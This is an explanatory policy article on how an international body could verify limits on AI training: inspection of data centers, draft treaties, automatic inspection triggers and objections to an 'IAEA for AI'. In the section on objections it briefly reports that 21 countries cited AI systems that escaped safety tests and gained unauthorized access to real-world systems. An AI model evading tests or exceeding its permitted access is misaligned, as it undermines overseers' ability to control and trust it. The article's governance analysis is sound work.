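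Whistleblowers could report a site that looks ordinary from outside, and large AI projects involve many people who might do so. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, probably without counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send employees to an office run by the inspectors. If every visit lasted equally long, the company could not tell who had reported something. A small, loyal and closely watched team might still keep a secret, and such teams will become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the work.

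Small sites matter because a training run can be split across them. Scher and Thiergart describe a run spread across 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using one large site, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

Training methods also improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later. A violation that satellites could detect in the first year of an agreement might therefore be too small for them to detect in the third.

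### Where the nuclear and chemical comparisons fail

Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the inventory a kilogram short, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. An owner can also delete a model without leaving a physical trace like uranium particles. Commitments made during the work would help inspectors detect deletion, because an owner who had destroyed the data could not later produce data that matched them. To prevent copying, companies could keep their models in a few well-guarded data centers, but Scher and Thiergart note that protecting them from the most capable governments could take many years.

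Monthly inspections make sense at a plutonium plant, but a data center can switch to forbidden work within minutes and switch back before inspectors get inside. Visits can confirm that the chips and monitoring devices are in place, but only devices that run all the time can record what the chips did between visits.

Managed access would protect secrets less well at a data center than at a chemical plant, because inspectors may need to test the secret itself. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the main product, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The computers may also hold customers' private data.

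Baker and colleagues propose automatic tests, run on secured computers, that report little more than whether the owner passed. This protects the weights but gives inspectors little to work with when a result is ambiguous. If people had to read the code, Scher and Thiergart suggest they could live at the site for a time with limited contact with their home country. Some of what they learned might be out of date within months.

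Inspections could also enable spying even if inspectors never see the model. A power meter in a data center could conceal an antenna, as some of UNSCOM's equipment did in Iraq. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, public designs and that the owner take apart a random sample of the devices. Inspectors would read the results on site, with an escort, so the devices would not need an internet connection.

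Military data centers would be the hardest to inspect, because their location may be secret as well. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive military equipment. They also want researchers to study data centers built into containers, which inspectors could verify before armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. It is not yet clear how inspectors could keep monitoring a container without learning where it was.

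## Proposals for an AI monitoring body

No international body has the right to inspect AI data centers, but some governments want to create one. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. According to Hallas (2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*), the call echoes a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also appealed to the UN for global cooperation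 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel does no monitoring. Its 40 members, who serve as individual experts, summarize research on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. They have no power to inspect a site, demand records or find a state in breach. A separate UN advisory board looked at what inspectors could check. Its brief, *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because nobody can yet reliably prove to others how a model works inside.

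### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed design comes from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a declared site.

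An Executive Council would govern the treaty, at first with only two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. The Council's members would pay for the technical body, and each could veto its decisions.

Declared sites would be verified continuously, for example by resident inspectors, cameras and power meters. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose activity could not be verified this way. Any run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft therefore combines mutual inspection with an international staff. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and less access for foreigners.

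The draft treaty would make China and the United States much harder to inspect against their will. Scher and colleagues model its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority at the OPCW votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires every Council member to agree, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Other countries would face stricter rules than the OPCW's and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

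Neither power would likely join without the veto. To compensate for it, each would independently use its intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to give both powers all its data. A country with credible evidence of forbidden work could also act alone, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. The Council would review an attack afterwards, but an attacker with a Council seat could veto any finding against itself.

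Smaller countries would have their own reasons to hesitate. They would have to register the location of nearly all their AI chips, and the technical body could not withhold that information from the United States or China. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips in a few known places are easier to disable. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out partly because it fears their data would help an attacker choose targets.

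The treaty would have no end date, so it would not need renewal. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Funding is the weak point, because both Council members would have to agree on the budget. The draft offers a way to include Taiwan, which is not in the UN. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and a similar arrangement could cover its AI chips.

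Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. They sketch a path in which the United States and China would first track chips and make limited declarations, then exchange confidential lists of data center locations each year, and later test verification methods together.

### An agency that grows in stages

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a five-phase plan that starts with existing institutions. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would first run evaluations and then share their results. Governments would agree on common standards at summits. An International AI Agency would check whether companies met those standards, at first only by checking whether they had published what they promised. Data center inspections would come in the last phase, and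 only at the largest sites. Inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

The IAEA also grew slowly. Belfield points out that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its members did not agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement to give countries a reason to join. Exporting countries would sell advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Buyers could not get around this by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto a halt in chip sales, since the decision would not go through the Council.

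However, the penalty would have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency might therefore give good assurance about Singapore or the United Arab Emirates but none about China.

### Three layers

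Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization rather than giving the work to the IAEA. They would model it on the OPCW, which has long experience with private companies. Its first layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that collects electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and measurements that companies volunteer. The second layer would be on-site inspections. The third would be a form of challenge inspection that unusual computing activity triggers automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation.

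The first layer borrows from the CTBTO, which watches for nuclear tests with a system of 337 facilities. The CTBTO is a good precedent for a monitoring network but not for starting inspections. The test-ban treaty has never taken effect, and even if it did, a member would have to request each inspection and at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
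|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may enter?** | Inspectors at declared sites; challenge teams if the whole Council agrees | Agency auditors, at the largest sites, in the last phase | Inspectors, after an alarm, at a member's request or on routine visits |
| **Who can end the mandate?** | The Council's members together; any country can leave | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Who pays?** | The Council's members | Not specified | Not specified |
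| **Who employs the inspectors?** | Largely the United States, China and other members | Apparently the agency | The new organization |
| **Who decides on violations?** | The Council, by consensus | The agency certifies compliance; voting rules not specified | Not specified |

The gaps in the table concern some of the problems that have hurt existing bodies most. Late American payments, for example, led the OPCW to plan a pause in its work, even though its treaty is permanent.

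### How an automatic trigger could fail

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the trigger to later work, but false alarms could decide whether it is usable at all. Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 data centers, and its software assesses each one once a day. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of normal days, the number of false alarms is:

1,000 × 365 × 0.01 = 3,650 a year

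The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025. To get down to 20 false alarms a year, the software could raise only one in about 18,000 daily assessments. It would probably have to flag only the most blatant activity.

Real violations would be rare. If five sites cheated in a year and the trigger caught four of them, inspectors would find about one violation for every 900 alarms at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. Even with only 20 false alarms that year, inspectors would find nothing on five out of six visits.

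Inspectors could first ask the operator for an explanation, check the meters or repeat a sample of the work, and visit only if the alarm remained unexplained. If these checks cleared up 95 percent of the false alarms, about 180 a year would remain, which is close to the OPCW's whole annual program. Checking first would also give a cheater time to stop before a visit, so the monitoring devices would have to keep recording in the meantime. Alarms would also come in clusters. When a company released a popular model, hundreds of sites might look unusual on the same day.

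Whoever set the trigger for inspections would have a lot of power. If governments voted on it, each would want a setting that suited its own companies, and they would argue about thresholds instead of accusations. If the inspectorate's scientists set it, governments might reject the resulting inspections. Publishing the setting would help cheaters stay just below it, but few states would admit inspectors based on a secret one.

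An automatic trigger for inspections would work best at declared data centers, which would supply the most detailed data. Challenge inspections, however, are needed mainly for undeclared sites. Electricity and export records might point to a hidden data center, but a cheating government could falsify or withhold them. The treaty could treat missing data as a trigger, although every broken meter would then cause a false alarm.

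The trigger removes the need for an accuser, but a state could still refuse entry, and inspectors would depend on the host to let them in, as the IAEA does in Iran. Russia and China disputed the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, which also needed no vote, and a trigger that depended on software would give a reluctant state much more to dispute.

The best remedy would be an agreed penalty for refusal, set in advance. Belfield's agreement could stop chip sales. Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch off chips that inspectors could not verify, and they mention hardware that would let the Council disable chips remotely. A remote switch would work fastest, but the United States and China would be very reluctant to give each other one.

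### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

The nuclear comparison still appeals to politicians. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Critics have attacked the idea since 2023, and Belfield answers three of their objections.

One difficulty is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Wasil notes that the use of atomic bombs in the Second World War had made the nuclear threat obvious before states founded the IAEA, while experts still argue about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat. Belfield replies that testing new models will supply the evidence. That reply looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because the 21 countries cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world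 systems, although the two leading AI powers did not sign.

Critics also object that AI is intangible software, which inspectors can't weigh or lock up. Belfield answers that training is a physical process. He expects the largest runs to need up to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, the output of a very large nuclear power plant. This is a good answer as long as the most capable models need huge data centers, but Belfield accepts that the case weakens if better methods let developers use fewer chips or spread them across more sites.

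The limits in the MIRI draft show how quickly that could happen. Someone with 16 H100s, the most that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the same chips could after three years train an equally capable model in:

730 days ÷ 3³ ≈ 27 days

The draft therefore also bans much research into better training methods. Researchers and their ideas would be far harder to monitor than data centers.

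The last objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments call it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Wasil claims more modestly that international inspectors supply information governments trust, but that enforcement depends on the great powers and compliance varies with politics. This fits the record in North Korea and Iran better. An AI agreement could still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, which Wasil suggests might mean 10, 30 or 50 years.

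Critics can also point out that a permanent inspectorate would be slow to create and quickly out of date. UNSCOM gained sweeping rights within months, but only because Iraq had just lost a war. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A treaty could settle the inspectors' rights and leave the methods to technical staff. The MIRI draft does this and also lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

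Money should be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no source for their estimates of AI engineers' pay, but if an inspectorate had to pay 300 specialists $1 million a year each, the total would be $300 million. That is more than the IAEA's regular annual budget for nuclear verification, but only a tenth of the price of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Persuading governments to pay inspectors far above normal UN salaries might be harder than finding the money. Many inspectors would not need to be AI engineers, since technicians can count servers and check seals.

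Finding enough qualified people could be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so 300 inspectors of that caliber would equal 6 percent of that number. Governments could lend experts, as they did to UNSCOM, but that arrangement made spying easier. A treaty that halted advanced AI research would put many researchers out of work, and an inspectorate could hire some of them. Scher and colleagues cite a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

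The most serious objection is that Washington and Beijing would not accept independent inspectors. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and propose giving both countries a veto. Belfield would start with the United States and its allies. Either plan might get an organization started, but neither would let it inspect both powers against their wishes.

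### Starting with a panel

A small panel could begin work without waiting for a treaty, using the trade records and company registries that investigators already search for smuggled chips. It could also run a public database. Krawec reviewed 24 IAEA tools and judged whether each could work for AI, considering the technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, the likely political support and the time required. The article discusses three of them in detail:

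| Tool | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by companies | Medium | Companies already publish some safety information but would have to agree to more |
| Full hardware inventory of each data center | Low | A central authority would have to demand it |

The inventory is rated low mainly because of the authority it would require, since counting chips is one of the easiest jobs for an inspector. The database would help a later inspectorate decide where to look, but its high rating does not mean it would find most violations. C4ADS traced only about 500 smuggled chips through public records. Krawec also suggests that a research program on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, come before any treaty body. The partnership is an existing initiative of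 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

The Security Council would be a poor sponsor for such a panel, because the United States or China could veto it or block the appointment of its members. The 21 countries that called for a new body could set one up themselves. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Singapore is home to Megaspeed, the chip buyer that American officials are investigating. But the panel would need Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records, and neither the United States nor Taiwan is among the signatories known to support the plan.

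The founders could avoid some of the older panels' problems by providing several years of funding, a testing laboratory, majority voting on reports and a rule on who takes over the panel's files if it closes. The panel would still have no right to enter a data center or find out what its chips were computing. Its reports might also give governments an excuse to put off creating an inspectorate with those powers.
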